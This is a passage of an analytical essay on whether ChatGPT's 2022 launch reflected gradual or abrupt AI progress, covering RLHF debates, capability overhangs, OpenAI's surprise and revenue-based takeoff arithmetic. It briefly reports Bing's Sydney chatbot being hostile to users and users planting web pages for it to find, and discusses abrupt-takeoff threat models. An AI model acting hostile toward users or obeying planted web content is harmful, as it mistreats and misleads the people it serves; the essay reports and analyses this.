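The reader who objected was Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong. He thought RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT and accounted for most of ChatGPT's success. He had been telling people for two years that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling language models. Habryka recalled that Christiano had doubted this, arguing that if RLHF were so valuable commercially, more people trying to build capable AI would already be working on it. He admitted that he might be misremembering the details.

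Part of Habryka's argument is wrong. RLHF was not the only change, since ChatGPT also used a newer base model, and Christiano replied that the gains from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 had been significant. Habryka also put the time between GPT-3 and ChatGPT at a year and a half, when it was two and a half years. Both corrections support the gradualist reading, because they add to the progress that people had missed.

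His better argument was that making a chatbot fit for public use by writing enough good examples of dialogue would have been much more laborious than using RLHF. It would also have given OpenAI less control over details, especially whether the model said offensive or controversial things, which he considered the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. Christiano replied that OpenAI had almost certainly used written examples as well (it had), and that earlier chatbots had failed mainly because their underlying models were far weaker.

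Other readers divided along the same lines. One had run small Turing tests with text-davinci-002 and found it unimpressive, but found ChatGPT much better at dialogue on the day it came out. Another had spent the previous month experimenting with GPT-3 and found the two interfaces about equally convenient, but thought ChatGPT kept track of a conversation far better. On the other side, one reader guessed that a journalist or investor who saw RLHF next to a cruder mixture of examples and clever prompts would be about equally impressed by both. These are anecdotes, but the two from people who had used both models suggest that ChatGPT's conversational ability felt new, as well as its free web page.

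Comparing ChatGPT with its closest relatives helps a little:

| System | Underlying model | Further training | Who could use it | Public reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT on the API, January 2022 | GPT-3 | Human feedback data, for following instructions | Developers | Slight |
| text-davinci-002, 2022 | GPT-3.5 | Demonstrations and the model's best-rated answers | Developers | Slight |
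| Anthropic's assistant, before ChatGPT | Anthropic's own | Dialogue and RLHF | Researchers | None |
| text-davinci-003, 28 November 2022 | GPT-3.5 | RLHF | Developers | Too brief to judge |
| ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | GPT-3.5 | Dialogue and RLHF | Anyone, free of charge | Enormous |

Anthropic's assistant shows that dialogue training and RLHF could not excite the public without public access, so the ability could exist for months without changing anyone's mind. The table provides much less evidence about the effect of RLHF. The best test would have been to leave text-davinci-003 on the API for half a year and see whether developers did much more with it than with text-davinci-002. That test was impossible because OpenAI released ChatGPT two days after text-davinci-003. A free chatbot with good dialogue training but no RLHF would also have been a useful comparison, but nobody offered one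 on the same scale in 2022.

It may not make sense to divide the credit for ChatGPT's effect between its tuning and its free web page. If it needed both, taking away either would have removed most of the effect, so most of it could be credited to either one. Christiano's argument depends on how good the replacement for RLHF would have been. He thought a company without RLHF could have got nearly the same result from example dialogues, while Habryka thought its product would have been much harder to sell.

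### Sydney as a test

In February 2023 Microsoft seemed to provide the missing comparison when it launched Bing Chat, a search chatbot known internally as Sydney. Within days people were posting conversations in which it was hostile to its users. The essayist Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had licensed an advanced model from OpenAI and rushed it out without the RLHF used on ChatGPT. He suggested that OpenAI might not have wanted to share years of user feedback and the material it had paid contractors to write.

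Habryka took this as new evidence. He argued that if Branwen was right, Microsoft had trained Sydney with the next best method after RLHF and ended up with a chatbot that was not economically viable. He added that 4chan users had been playing with ChatGPT for some time with much less disastrous results. He offered to bet that if Microsoft tried to repair Sydney with more examples and no RLHF, its failures would still be substantially worse than ChatGPT's.

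The training history, however, was a guess. Simon Willison, a programmer who quoted Branwen's comment on his blog and partly shared his suspicions, called it speculation. The evidence was circumstantial. Microsoft's most detailed account of the training did not mention RLHF, and Sydney tended to repeat itself, as base models do. A Microsoft employee who regularly corrected mistaken claims about Bing online had not corrected this one. But Microsoft could have left RLHF out of its account for many reasons, and the employee's silence is even weaker evidence.

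Even if the guess was right, Sydney differed from ChatGPT in other ways. Altman agreed in the 2025 Stratechery interview that the new Bing was the first launch of GPT-4, so its underlying model was stronger than ChatGPT's. It also searched the web, and some users deliberately planted pages for it to find. One reader of Christiano's post thought Microsoft had trained Sydney badly. The reader pointed out that text-davinci-002 and LaMDA, a Google dialogue model from early 2022, had no RLHF training, yet did not repeat themselves the way Sydney did. Habryka found poor data a quite plausible explanation but remained somewhat skeptical.

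Sydney also tested the wrong thing for the gradualist argument, which is about how the public came to realise what language models could do. Sydney might show that a company needs RLHF to keep a chatbot from embarrassing it. Another reader had earlier guessed that RLHF adds little to a model's good answers and does more to prevent bad ones, which may decide whether a company dares to release the model. But Sydney astonished people too, so if Microsoft really had skipped RLHF, that would be some evidence that people did not need an RLHF-trained model to be amazed. It would also mean that a cautious company might never have shown them a model without RLHF.

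### Ten billion dollars and a few weeks

Habryka guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI research as roughly $10 billion of extra investment, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF. Christiano thought $10 billion was far too high. He wrote that many other things had also affected investment in AI, including the existence of OpenAI, decisions by Google's leaders, GPT-3, and the surprising effectiveness of the transformer (the neural network design behind these models). If each got as much credit as Habryka gave ChatGPT, the total would be many times the investment there was to explain.

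Part of the disagreement arose because Christiano had not realised how broadly Habryka was defining investment. Habryka was counting all AI spending, including what large companies spend internally, and guessed it would be $200–500 billion in 2023. He thought the total could easily vary by half from year to year, and that about half of that variation depended on whether products took off. Successes like ChatGPT would then account for $50–125 billion of the variation, and $10 billion would be 8–20% of that. Christiano was happy to accept that ChatGPT had raised total spending by 2–5%.

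He also corrected the arithmetic in Habryka's favor. When many independent causes affect a total, their variances add, so the total typically varies by less than the sum of their separate effects. If annual investment typically varies by $100 billion, 100 independent causes could each move it by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100². His list of other influences therefore proved less than it seemed to, since many of them could each matter as much as ChatGPT without exceeding the usual variation in investment.

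Another reader thought Habryka's totals were inflated. If four technology companies each spent $50 billion, at $900,000 per worker including equipment, each would employ about 55,000 people on AI, out of a total staff of 100,000 to 200,000. The reader guessed that the big companies were spending closer to $50 billion in total. If so, $10 billion would be a fifth of their spending, and Christiano's agreement that ChatGPT had added a few percent would no longer support Habryka's figure.

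They then estimated how much sooner the extra investment would bring artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. Christiano guessed that raising total investment by 2–5% would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. He put the whole effect of the ChatGPT release at one to four weeks, while Habryka put it at eight to 16. Habryka thought the extra money would go more directly into AGI than most AI spending does, so he gave it three to five times the usual weight. Applied to Christiano's one or two weeks, that multiplier gives three to ten weeks. The rest of Habryka's estimate came from the possibility that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse. Both thought new entrants to the field might matter at least as much as AGI arriving sooner.

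These figures are estimates, and both men said how uncertain they were. Habryka raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half after reading that an estimated 13 million people a day were using it in January, which was much more than he had expected. GPT-4 came out about 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If Christiano was right that GPT-4 would have woken people up anyway, then ChatGPT brought the awakening forward by about 15 weeks, and it could hardly have brought AGI forward by more than that. Habryka's upper figure of 16 weeks would mean that every week of earlier public excitement brought AGI a full week closer. An effect that large would require ChatGPT to have set off something GPT-4 would not have, and this is what the dispute is about.

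Christiano saw this as a lasting difference between himself and Habryka. He tends to think that fundamentals decide how a technology develops, while Habryka thinks more depends on particular events. The gradualist reading of ChatGPT holds only if Christiano is at least roughly right about this.

### Would people have found out anyway?

Much of what OpenAI has disclosed since supports Christiano's guess about GPT-4. In the 2025 interview, Altman said that OpenAI originally planned to launch a chatbot with GPT-4, which it then expected to release in January 2023. Most people at the company did not think a GPT-3.5 chatbot would be very good. Altman and a few others worried that releasing GPT-4 and the chat interface together would feel to the public like a machine passing the Turing test, so they decided to release the interface first, with the weaker model. Altman thinks ChatGPT would have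 gone far more viral if it had launched with GPT-4. Brockman told Stratechery that he had mainly wanted the November launch to get the infrastructure ready for GPT-4, which he said he already knew would change the world.

So without the November release, the public would probably have met a much better chatbot a few months later. That supports the claim that the gap was about to close. It also means the shock would have been bigger, because the real jump in exam scores came with GPT-4. Altman's account is a recollection from more than two years later, and it flatters him. But if it is accurate, the public saw progress in smaller steps partly because a few people at one company chose to release it that way.

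ChatGPT did not completely close the gap between what people believed AI could do and what it could actually do. OpenAI had already had GPT-4 for about three months when ChatGPT came out, so people who based their beliefs on ChatGPT in December 2022 were already out of date.

Since then people have fallen behind and caught up again more than once. In January 2025 a free chatbot from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek caused a sensation, and Thompson suggested to Altman that some of its admirers had tried ChatGPT early on, never revised their opinion, and missed all the models in between. The measured trend had moved a little by then. DeepSeek's chatbot offered a reasoning model, and the first reasoning models, in September 2024, had been somewhat ahead of the older trend. But people who had kept up with new models had already seen most of what DeepSeek's new users were discovering.

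Steady progress can produce these shocks without a jump in ability. If ability rises by *r* points a year, someone who tries the latest model only every *T* years will notice an improvement of *rT* points all at once. Epoch's index has lately been rising by 14 points a year, so a person who checks every two years would see a 28-point improvement, almost four times the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Someone who checks every month would see an improvement of only about one point.

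The next case was coding agents, which use a language model to write, run and correct software over many steps. In early 2026, opinion about them shifted quickly, even among people who followed AI closely. Brockman conceded some truth in the charge that OpenAI had been late to this "agentic moment". Epoch describes reasoning models from September 2024 to September 2026 with a single line and no separate step for early 2026, which counts against a large jump in general ability at that time. But a straight line can hide a small step, and an index made from test scores may miss much of what makes an agent useful on a long job.

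Thompson himself attributed the change to agents' new ability to write things down and so remember them. Brockman agreed that this had worked astonishingly well. Two years earlier, he said, people would have thought that models needed to hold far more text in view at once, but shorter spans and a "scratchpad" of notes had gone "unreasonably far". If they are right, some of the change in 2026 came from a simple addition to steadily improving models, as did some of the change in 2022. More than perception would then have changed, because an agent that keeps notes can finish jobs that the same model could not finish without them.

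In 2023, Altman described progress as one continual curve. Brockman's description was slightly different. He said that everything is exponential when one zooms out, but that one sees paradigm shifts when one zooms in. He was discussing how models remember things, and attributed the idea to the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Both descriptions can be true of the same history. But someone who has to respond to AI within months has to deal with the shifts Brockman described, and a curve that looks smooth over a decade may not give them much warning.

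Wide use of these systems does not necessarily close the gap. Brockman put ChatGPT's audience at a billion and thought perhaps a third of Americans used it every week. He also said that chat is not necessarily a good way to benefit from more intelligent models, particularly for people who use it in place of a search engine. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe every week will see little difference between last year's model and one that can do an afternoon of a programmer's work.

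## The warning reading: a small added step released a large ability

The coding agents of 2026 are a problem for anyone who thinks that only perceptions jump, because letting a model keep notes costs almost nothing compared with training it. ChatGPT can look like an earlier case. OpenAI took an existing model, spent a little on tuning it and putting it on a web page, and ended up with something so much more useful that it surprised the company's own staff. Nothing obvious prevents the same from happening to a model whose unused abilities are dangerous, and a smooth record of progress in training would give no warning of it.

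How strongly ChatGPT supports this argument depends on how much of the reaction was to abilities OpenAI had newly brought into use and how much was to abilities people had overlooked.

### Overhang and perception

A capability overhang is ability that a model already has but that people cannot use until somebody takes a further step, such as tuning, a better prompt, a tool or an interface, that takes few resources compared with training the model. In a perception gap, people could use the ability today but don't know it is there. Somebody who asked GPT-3 to explain the moon landing and got back a list of similar requests had encountered an overhang. A copywriter who never tried text-davinci-002 in mid-2022, although it could have done some of the work, is an example of a perception gap.

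Suppose that someone believes the best available model has usefulness *B*, that its real usefulness to that person is *U*, and that after the cheap step it will be *V*. The perception gap is *U* − *B* and the overhang is *V* − *U*. When a company takes the step and the person tries the result, the surprise is

*V* − *B* = (*V* − *U*) + (*U* − *B*).

The size of the surprise does not show whether the perception gap or the overhang was larger. In an invented example, the public rates the models at 10 and tuning raises their real ability to 50, so the surprise is 40 points. Three quarters of that is perception gap if the real figure before tuning was 40, but nearly all of it is overhang if the figure was 15. The surprise is the same in both cases, so ChatGPT's hundred million users are not enough to settle the dispute between the gradualists and their critics.

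The reactions of people who already knew the older models well are better evidence, because these people had almost no perception gap and whatever surprised them was mostly overhang. The few who compared ChatGPT with the models they had been using found it clearly better at keeping up a conversation, although exam scores barely changed. They saw some overhang, but not enough to explain the public's reaction.

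The overhang also depends on who is using the model, because an expert can get results from a base model that a beginner cannot. Within days of the launch, a man who worked in higher education and had never formally learned to code told a journalist friend that he had made a half-decent Excel macro with ChatGPT and saved a few hours. A programmer could have got something similar from OpenAI's API months earlier, but the models available then were of no practical use to the man.

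### Clark's warning about hidden abilities

Jack Clark, who co-founded Anthropic after four years at OpenAI, did the most to popularise the phrase "capability overhang" for language models. He used it in issue 310 of his AI research newsletter, *Import AI*, on 28 November 2022, two days before ChatGPT came out (Clark, 2022). He was discussing a list of 137 "emergent" abilities compiled by the researcher Jason Wei, such as arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions on college medicine. Small models are very bad at these tasks, but models beyond a certain size are much better at them. Clark pointed out that researchers knew about these abilities only because somebody had built a test for each one. There were presumably others that nobody had thought to test for, and he concluded that "today's models are far more capable than we think". Journalists were applying the phrase to ChatGPT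 within days of its release.

An emergent ability appears when a developer trains a bigger model, which is expensive, while an overhang is ability that a cheap step would bring out of an existing model. Clark connected the two by supposing that large models contain abilities their developers have not found. Strictly speaking, his sentence about what "we think" describes another perception gap, this one among researchers.

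Clark had a better example in January 2023. Google and DeepMind had started from Flan-PaLM, a model that already followed instructions, and had experts look for weaknesses in its answers to medical questions. The companies then developed prompts for particular kinds of question and did a small amount of tuning. Clinicians judged 92.6% of the resulting system's answers to be in line with the scientific consensus, compared with 92.9% of answers written by clinicians. Google's researchers credited the tuning with helping to close the gap between the model and clinicians. Clark rated the system about as good as a medical professional, adding only that "caveats apply", and thought the result showed how experiments with phrasing could produce "extraordinarily powerful capability jumps without retraining the model". He also thought overhangs were getting larger as models grew.

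In March 2023, Clark said that neither OpenAI nor its partners knew the true extent of GPT-4's abilities at release, and that people therefore did not know the full extent of its possible misuses either (quoted in Willison, 2023). Clark (2025) was still using the term almost three years later in *Import AI 438*, by then applying it to hacking.

In The Independent's *AI has started to display ‘compounding exponential’ progress*, Clark described roughly linear progress from the 1960s to 2010, exponential progress after that, and something faster still by the time of writing. This curve has no break, and Clark was not predicting a single jump to superintelligence. He warned that people may follow the curve closely and still not know what the latest model can do.

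He and his colleagues at Anthropic had made this point more generally nine months before ChatGPT. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) argued that a model's average error in predicting text falls predictably as developers add data and computing power, but that nobody can predict in the same way which abilities it will have. Companies can therefore invest with some confidence that the next model will be better, without knowing what it will be better at.

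Because errors compound over many steps, a small improvement in a model's reliability helps most on jobs of intermediate length. Suppose the improvement raises the model's chance of getting each step right from 95% to 99%, and one mistake ruins the job. The chance of success then rises by four points on a one-step job and from 13% to 67% on a 40-step job, but stays below 1% on a 500-step job. Most exams consist of short questions, so their scores would barely change.

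The calculation is only a rough guide, because real models can sometimes notice and correct their mistakes. But it supports the claim that smooth scores don't guarantee smooth effects. Gwern Branwen made a related point during the argument about Sydney, writing that the small difference in accuracy between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 might be of little use in predicting how profitable each would be once hostile users got hold of it.

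Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called these gains from small added steps "unhobbling" in a 2024 series of essays. He presented them as a regular source of progress, alongside more computing power and better algorithms. That puts him closer to the gradualists than the word might suggest. If developers keep finding such gains at a steady rate, those gains are part of the trend. The warning is stronger if the gains arrive irregularly and some are much larger than others.

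### What Yudkowsky and MIRI made of ChatGPT

Eliezer Yudkowsky does not make this argument in his best-known remarks on ChatGPT, although he had said for years that a small change in design could open up a huge range of abilities, and ChatGPT seemed to be an example.

*Full Transcript*, the transcript of his February 2023 interview on the podcast Bankless, opens with ChatGPT. "This thing alone cannot end the world," he said, apparently meaning ChatGPT. He was worried about the money that people were "blindly and helplessly" putting into AI, some of which he thought would probably end up accomplishing something. This concern is about investment, not the size of the step from GPT-3.5 to ChatGPT, and it is close to what Habryka and Christiano were arguing about at the time.

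Later that year the interviewer Coleman Hughes told Yudkowsky that ChatGPT seemed pretty nice and asked what there was to fear. According to a transcript posted by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, Yudkowsky began his answer with "We don't understand the things that we build." That is closer to Clark's view, since people who do not understand a model cannot be sure what a further step would bring out of it. But Yudkowsky was arguing about AI in general, and the remark about ChatGPT was Hughes's.

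The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) focused on ChatGPT's effect on public opinion. In a strategy update, MIRI (2024) wrote that developments like ChatGPT's release seemed to have shifted the "Overton window", the range of ideas that people are willing to discuss seriously. It said policymakers and others were discussing the risk of human extinction from AI much more, and better. MIRI thought safety research was very unlikely to succeed in time, but it found "a glimmer of hope" in this change. The gradualists also thought people's beliefs had changed, though MIRI drew different conclusions from that shift.

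None of these remarks depends on the idea that a small addition had released a large ability. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who also expects an abrupt takeoff, says language models are not much evidence about it. A reader on an AI safety forum came closer to the warning, because he worried about small additions to an existing model. He had tried several of OpenAI's earlier models, and after ChatGPT's release he wrote that he was now more worried that a future GPT, with some tuning and a longer-lasting memory, might come close enough to human level to improve on its own methods without a better algorithm.

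### What OpenAI's staff failed to foresee

ChatGPT's popularity surprised people at OpenAI. In the OpenAI Podcast's *Inside ChatGPT, AI assistants, and building at OpenAI* (2025), Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, recalled assuming on the first day after launch that the dashboard counting users was broken. On the second he thought that some Japanese Reddit users had discovered ChatGPT and that it might be a local phenomenon. On the third he accepted that it was going viral but was sure it would die off, and by the fourth he thought it would change the world. The host, who was also at the company then, remembered Altman telling staff at the Christmas party, several weeks after launch, that the excitement would fade.

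People tell such stories partly because they are flattering, but OpenAI's lack of preparation supports them. Turley's team had set up almost nothing to run a popular product. They ran out of chips and database connections, and the site often went down. Through the winter break, they relied on an outage page that showed visitors a short poem about the site being down.

Some of the staff had doubted that the model was good enough to release. The night before the launch, Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, asked it ten difficult questions and thought only about five of the answers were acceptable, and his colleagues debated whether to go ahead. In January 2023 Greg Brockman told Fortune that he had been among those who did not know if it would work. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, called the result "definitely surprising". *OpenAI execs shocked by ChatGPT’s popularity*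 (Tech Newsday, 2023) reports that Brockman also described the public release as a last resort, after testers had not known what to ask the chatbot and an attempt to build expert chatbots for particular fields had failed.

These accounts show that OpenAI did not foresee ChatGPT's effect, but most of them concern demand for the model, not its ability. The podcast's host recalled that in tests the new system had looked the same as a model that had been out for months, with an interface that required less prompting. Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, was as surprised as Turley. Both attributed the doubts, much as Agarwal had, to how quickly people get used to a model they work on. In the terms used above, the staff knew *U* quite well and misjudged the public's *B*. A company could make that mistake about a harmless product without being at risk of misjudging a dangerous one.

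The testers are a better case for the warning. Some of them had access to the model and could not work out what it was good for, and then a million strangers found thousands of uses in five days. A small group of people, even paid ones, may miss things that a large and motivated crowd finds quickly. If that is true of Excel macros, it is probably true of some harmful uses as well, so a developer who relies on a few hundred testers should be less confident that they have found those uses. This part of the episode best fits Clark's argument, but it shows only that OpenAI didn't know what people would do with ChatGPT, not that the last round of tuning had created most of those uses.

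Turley himself resisted the idea of a sudden change. He said there is no single level of ability at which everyone agrees a model has become useful, because usefulness is a spectrum.

### Why no chatbot came sooner

If a small step could turn GPT-3.5 into the fastest-growing application in history, we would expect someone to have taken it sooner. Altman explained that OpenAI believed people wanted to interact with language models through dialogue and kept trying to get developers to build something like that, but "people wouldn't quite do it".

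On this account, a whole industry ignored a valuable, openly available improvement for months, which would count against Christiano's assumption that companies seeking profit do not leave large, easy gains unmade for long. Yudkowsky had attacked that assumption in their 2021 exchange by pointing to financial markets. Traders have every reason to react to news early, yet in his view they had reacted late to the mortgage crisis, Covid and the troubles of Evergrande, a Chinese property developer. He asked why wise investment should force the economic effects of AI to come early and smoothly if even markets swing late and wildly.

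Altman's account leaves out that OpenAI for a long time forbade most of the interesting uses of chatbots on its API, so developers could not have built something like ChatGPT without breaking the rules. It isn't clear how much of the ten months before ChatGPT the ban covered. OpenAI may have started encouraging chatbots once it had relaxed the rules, in which case developers had much less time than Altman implies. Either way, the absence of a popular chatbot is weaker evidence that developers missed the idea than it first seems.

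Anthropic's unreleased assistant supports the same reading. The company's staff had seen the step and taken it, but chose not to sell the result. Habryka thought Anthropic should not count as an independent case because much of its staff came from OpenAI. He pointed out that no other laboratory focused on advancing AI had set up its own RLHF system, and took this as a sign that other companies would not soon have done the same work. The lack of such systems also means that very few organisations were able to take the step.

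The added step took little computing power but years of research. Christiano first posted about the idea in 2015 and began working on it full-time at OpenAI in 2017. A prototype with language models that year did not look promising enough to expand. Geoffrey Irving started a larger team in 2018, which built much of the infrastructure it needed and finished its first project on tuning language models in 2019. Christiano later took over the team, which refined the method until it seemed ready for products, and other colleagues then applied it to OpenAI's products. OpenAI could tune ChatGPT quickly in 2022 because people had spent about five years developing the method, publishing much of their work along the way.

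So the claim that a small step turned an existing model into something much more useful is only partly right. The step took little computation, ordinary users gained a lot from it, and most of the improvement in following instructions had come with InstructGPT. But the people best placed to take the step had been working towards it for years, and rules and deliberate restraint explain at least part of the delay.

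This weakens the argument that nobody could have seen ChatGPT coming, but it is not entirely reassuring. Whether a company withholds an ability or never notices it, an overhang builds up for everyone outside, and the public and the government encounter the ability all at once. The difference matters mostly to people inside the industry, who would have had warning only in the first case.

### Christiano's own overhang argument

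Christiano explained ChatGPT's impact mainly by what people had failed to appreciate, but he also thought overhangs were dangerous. In his January 2023 essay on RLHF, he wrote that avoiding the method "at best introduces an important overhang". People would underestimate AI for longer, which would slow progress for a while but lead to "faster and more abrupt change later as people realize they've been wrong".

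By "overhang" he meant something nearer to the perception gap, since the problem he described was that people are wrong about AI. But if the industry declined to tune its models, they would also stay hard to use, so both gaps would grow together. He thought the same about money. If activists held down spending on training, companies could increase it much faster later, since a company can multiply a small budget more quickly than a large one. He would therefore rather that the training run for the first AI able to transform the economy cost $10 billion than $1 billion.

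Christiano wanted the change spread out because he expects most of the effective safety work to come when people are working with systems close to being dangerous and can study their failures. He values time gained earlier less, and he guessed that the harm from overhangs cancels out most of the benefit of slowing down. Critics who think the years before dangerous systems arrive are valuable in themselves will not accept that guess. Christiano added later that bringing forward a ChatGPT-style awakening by a week was not a major harm and was plausibly good, because people in 2018 were not doing much per week to reduce the risk.

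This concession brings the two readings closer together than their supporters usually suggest. Christiano thinks progress stays smooth only if people use each new ability soon after it becomes available, which a ban, caution or a failure of imagination could prevent. People who take ChatGPT as a warning can accept this, but they disagree with him about how reliably companies will keep using up overhangs as they form.

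In March 2023 an opinion piece in Pirate Wires (2023) claimed that Altman was deliberately managing OpenAI's releases to produce a slow takeoff, so that people could absorb each advance before the next. Launching a chatbot with GPT-3.5 before GPT-4 fits that theory. But a company can only ration abilities it knows about, and OpenAI's staff were astonished by what the public did with a model they considered mediocre. Releasing in stages is a sensible way to deal with a perception gap, but it helps much less with an overhang that the company has not discovered.

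### How large the next step might be

The argument from ChatGPT to future danger still needs a reason to expect the next small step to have a large effect. ChatGPT shows that this can happen, but a single case doesn't show how often it does. ChatGPT is well known because it succeeded, while few people have heard of the chatbots for particular fields that OpenAI built in the same period, which failed. Developers presumably try many such additions that do little.

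Clark's claim that overhangs grow with scale would supply the missing reason if it were well established, but his evidence in January 2023 was mostly one medical system, which is not enough to show a trend. Christiano's experience gives the claim some indirect support. He had expected more ambitious ways of supervising models, such as having them debate each other or splitting a task into smaller ones, to start working on a mid-sized version of GPT-3, but they needed a model about a hundred times larger. Methods that do nothing on small models can therefore begin to work on big ones, and even a person who helped invent them can be badly wrong about when. Christiano was wrong in the safer direction. The warning is about surprises in the other direction, such as a method that starts working on a model a hundred times smaller than expected.

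There is also reason to expect smaller steps. In 2022 OpenAI had put little effort into getting the most out of its models, but developers have since used reinforcement learning heavily to bring out easily reached abilities. Some in the AI safety community therefore guess that the overhang has stayed level or shrunk since GPT-4. They expect it to be smallest on tasks like those used in training, where a computer can often check the answer, and perhaps considerable on messier tasks whose results are hard to judge.

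This suggests a rough way to estimate the maximum size of the next step. A developer can measure how well a model does on the kinds of task it trained on, and assume pessimistically that better tuning would let it do equally well on messy jobs of similar difficulty. If a hypothetical model succeeds at 90% of programming problems like those it trained on and 50% of messy jobs, a small amount of further tuning should add no more than about 40 percentage points. A developer could make this estimate before releasing a model. As far as their accounts reveal, nobody at OpenAI had tried to do so for conversation in 2022.

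The limit applies only while the model spends about as much computation on each task as it did in training, so it implies little about a step that lets a model work for much longer, remember what it has done, or divide a job among many copies of itself. Letting agents keep notes was partly such a step.

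## Whether the episode is evidence about takeoff at all

Gradualists and people who take ChatGPT as a warning both assume that the history of language models is evidence about takeoff. Steven Byrnes doubts this. He expects an abrupt takeoff to come from AI that learns much as the human brain does, and he thinks language models will never become that kind of AI. His forecast would have been the same whether ChatGPT was a smooth step or a sudden one.

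Byrnes argued about this with Paul Christiano in 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release, under a post by Christiano on an AI safety forum. Christiano had complained that people who expect an abrupt takeoff, particularly Yudkowsky, were not admitting that recent events counted against their view. He meant the money AI was starting to earn, not how quickly ChatGPT had gained users or the gap between what people believed and what models could do.

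### Christiano's argument from revenue

Christiano thought most people on both sides accept that AI will eventually make the economy grow explosively, but disagree about how much it will do before then. On the gradual view, general AI systems will earn tens of trillions of dollars a year shortly before explosive growth, so automating the rest of the economy will look like a continuation of the trend. On the abrupt view, they will earn less. Christiano did not know how much less, so he allowed for anything between $10 million a year, the impact ten people in a basement might have, and $10 trillion, just below the gradual figure.

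He spread the abrupt view's forecast evenly over this range on a logarithmic scale, which gives every tenfold increase the same probability. There are six tenfold increases between $10 million and $10 trillion, so each gets one sixth. The rest is arithmetic:

1. Christiano guessed that large, general deep-learning systems would earn about $1 billion in 2023.
2. Two of the six tenfold increases lie between $10 million and $1 billion, which is a third of the range.
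3. The abrupt view therefore gave a one-in-three chance that takeoff would come before AI earned $1 billion. It did not come, and the abrupt view had given that outcome a probability of 2/3.
4. The gradual view practically guaranteed the same outcome, so its probability there is about 1.
5. What happened was 1 ÷ 2/3 = 3/2 times as probable on the gradual view as on the abrupt one.

The 3/2 is a likelihood ratio, and people should multiply their odds by it. By the time AI earns $100 billion a year, four of the six steps are gone, only a third of the abrupt forecast is left, and the ratio is 3. In general, if the abrupt view's range runs from *L* to *H* and AI now earns *x* a year, the ratio is

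log(*H*/*L*) / log(*H*/*x*).

How much this changes anyone's mind depends on where they start. According to Astral Codex Ten, Christiano himself thought there was about a one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff. That makes the odds 2 to 1 for a gradual one. A ratio of 3/2 raises them to 3 to 1, which leaves the fast takeoff at 25%, and a ratio of 3 raises them to 6 to 1, which leaves it at about 14%. Somebody who started out 90% sure of an abrupt takeoff would drop to 86% and then to 75%. (Christiano gave his one-in-three before this exchange, and he usually defines takeoff by the growth of world output, so the figures only illustrate the size of the effect.)

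Christiano also allowed a higher ceiling. Byrnes had mentioned that the internet's impact was above $10 trillion. Christiano doubted that figure, but said that on his usual definition the question is not technically settled until AI reaches about $100 trillion a year, so a generous critic could put the top of the range there. That adds a seventh step, which makes the ratio 7/5, or 1.4, at $1 billion and 7/3, or about 2.3, at $100 billion.

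Until takeoff happens, the argument can only count against the abrupt view. Christiano admitted this and thought it unavoidable. If Alice expects the world to end on a fixed date and Bob expects it to end at some random moment before then, Bob's view becomes slightly less credible each day the world survives. In the same way, the abrupt view becomes less credible with each tenfold rise in revenue.

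One reader restated the argument as saying that Yudkowsky thought AGI might have come by now, Christiano did not, and it hasn't come, so belief should shift somewhat from Yudkowsky to Christiano. The reader added that it should shift just as much towards people who think AGI is impossible. That is a fair limit on the argument, since people who expect no takeoff could also have predicted a billion-dollar AI industry. The reader also thought Christiano had misdescribed Yudkowsky's view. In the reader's version, early AI systems are not especially weak, and their revenue grows at some ordinary rate until AGI interrupts it, perhaps after AI has become a ten-trillion-dollar industry but probably before. Revenue growth then measures time passing without AGI, so each tenfold increase counts more against someone who expected AGI soon than against someone who expected it late.

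### What AI earns now

In 2023 Christiano thought AI revenue was on track to reach $10 billion within two or three years, if not sooner. He also thought the technology of the time could bring in $10–100 billion a year without further progress. Revenue has since passed both figures, though the models have also improved a great deal.

Most of the published revenue figures are run rates, which project a recent month's sales over a full year. Sherwood News (2026), in *OpenAI’s ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*, gives the company's own figures of $6 billion for 2024 and over $20 billion for 2025. The later figures come from the press. The Business Times (August 2026), in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI’s revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*, put OpenAI above $40 billion. Less than seven weeks later, Axios (September 2026), in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, reported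 almost $70 billion, citing unnamed sources. The rise is so steep that the two reports may have counted different things. Reuters (August 2026), in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, put Anthropic above $65 billion at the end of July, citing a single source.

The two companies' combined run rate is about $135 billion if the higher OpenAI figure is right and about $105 billion if the lower one is. The difference hardly matters on a logarithmic scale, with a likelihood ratio of 3.2 for the higher total and 3.0 for the lower. Actual sales for the calendar year will be lower than the run rate, but even half of $135 billion gives a ratio of 2.8. Both totals also leave out Google and every other company that sells AI.

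Christiano thought that cost might be a better measure than revenue, because revenue depends on accounting details such as whether a transaction happens inside one firm or between two. AI is further along when measured by cost than by revenue. Tom's Hardware (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...*, added up the four companies' planned investment for the year. Not all of that is for AI, and it pays for future capacity as well as present use. Nvidia's accounts are a partial check on the total. Fortune (August 2026), in *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates*, reported that Nvidia sold $89 billion of data center products in a single quarter, though much of that is the four companies' spending counted again.

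| Yearly figure for AI | Kind of figure | Ratio, $10 trillion ceiling | Ratio, $100 trillion ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | Christiano's guess for 2023 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| $100 billion | Christiano's example | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| $135 billion | OpenAI and Anthropic, run rates from press reports | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| $725 billion | Planned investment by four companies, 2026 | 5.3 | 3.3 |
| $1 trillion | Not yet reached | 6.0 | 3.5 |

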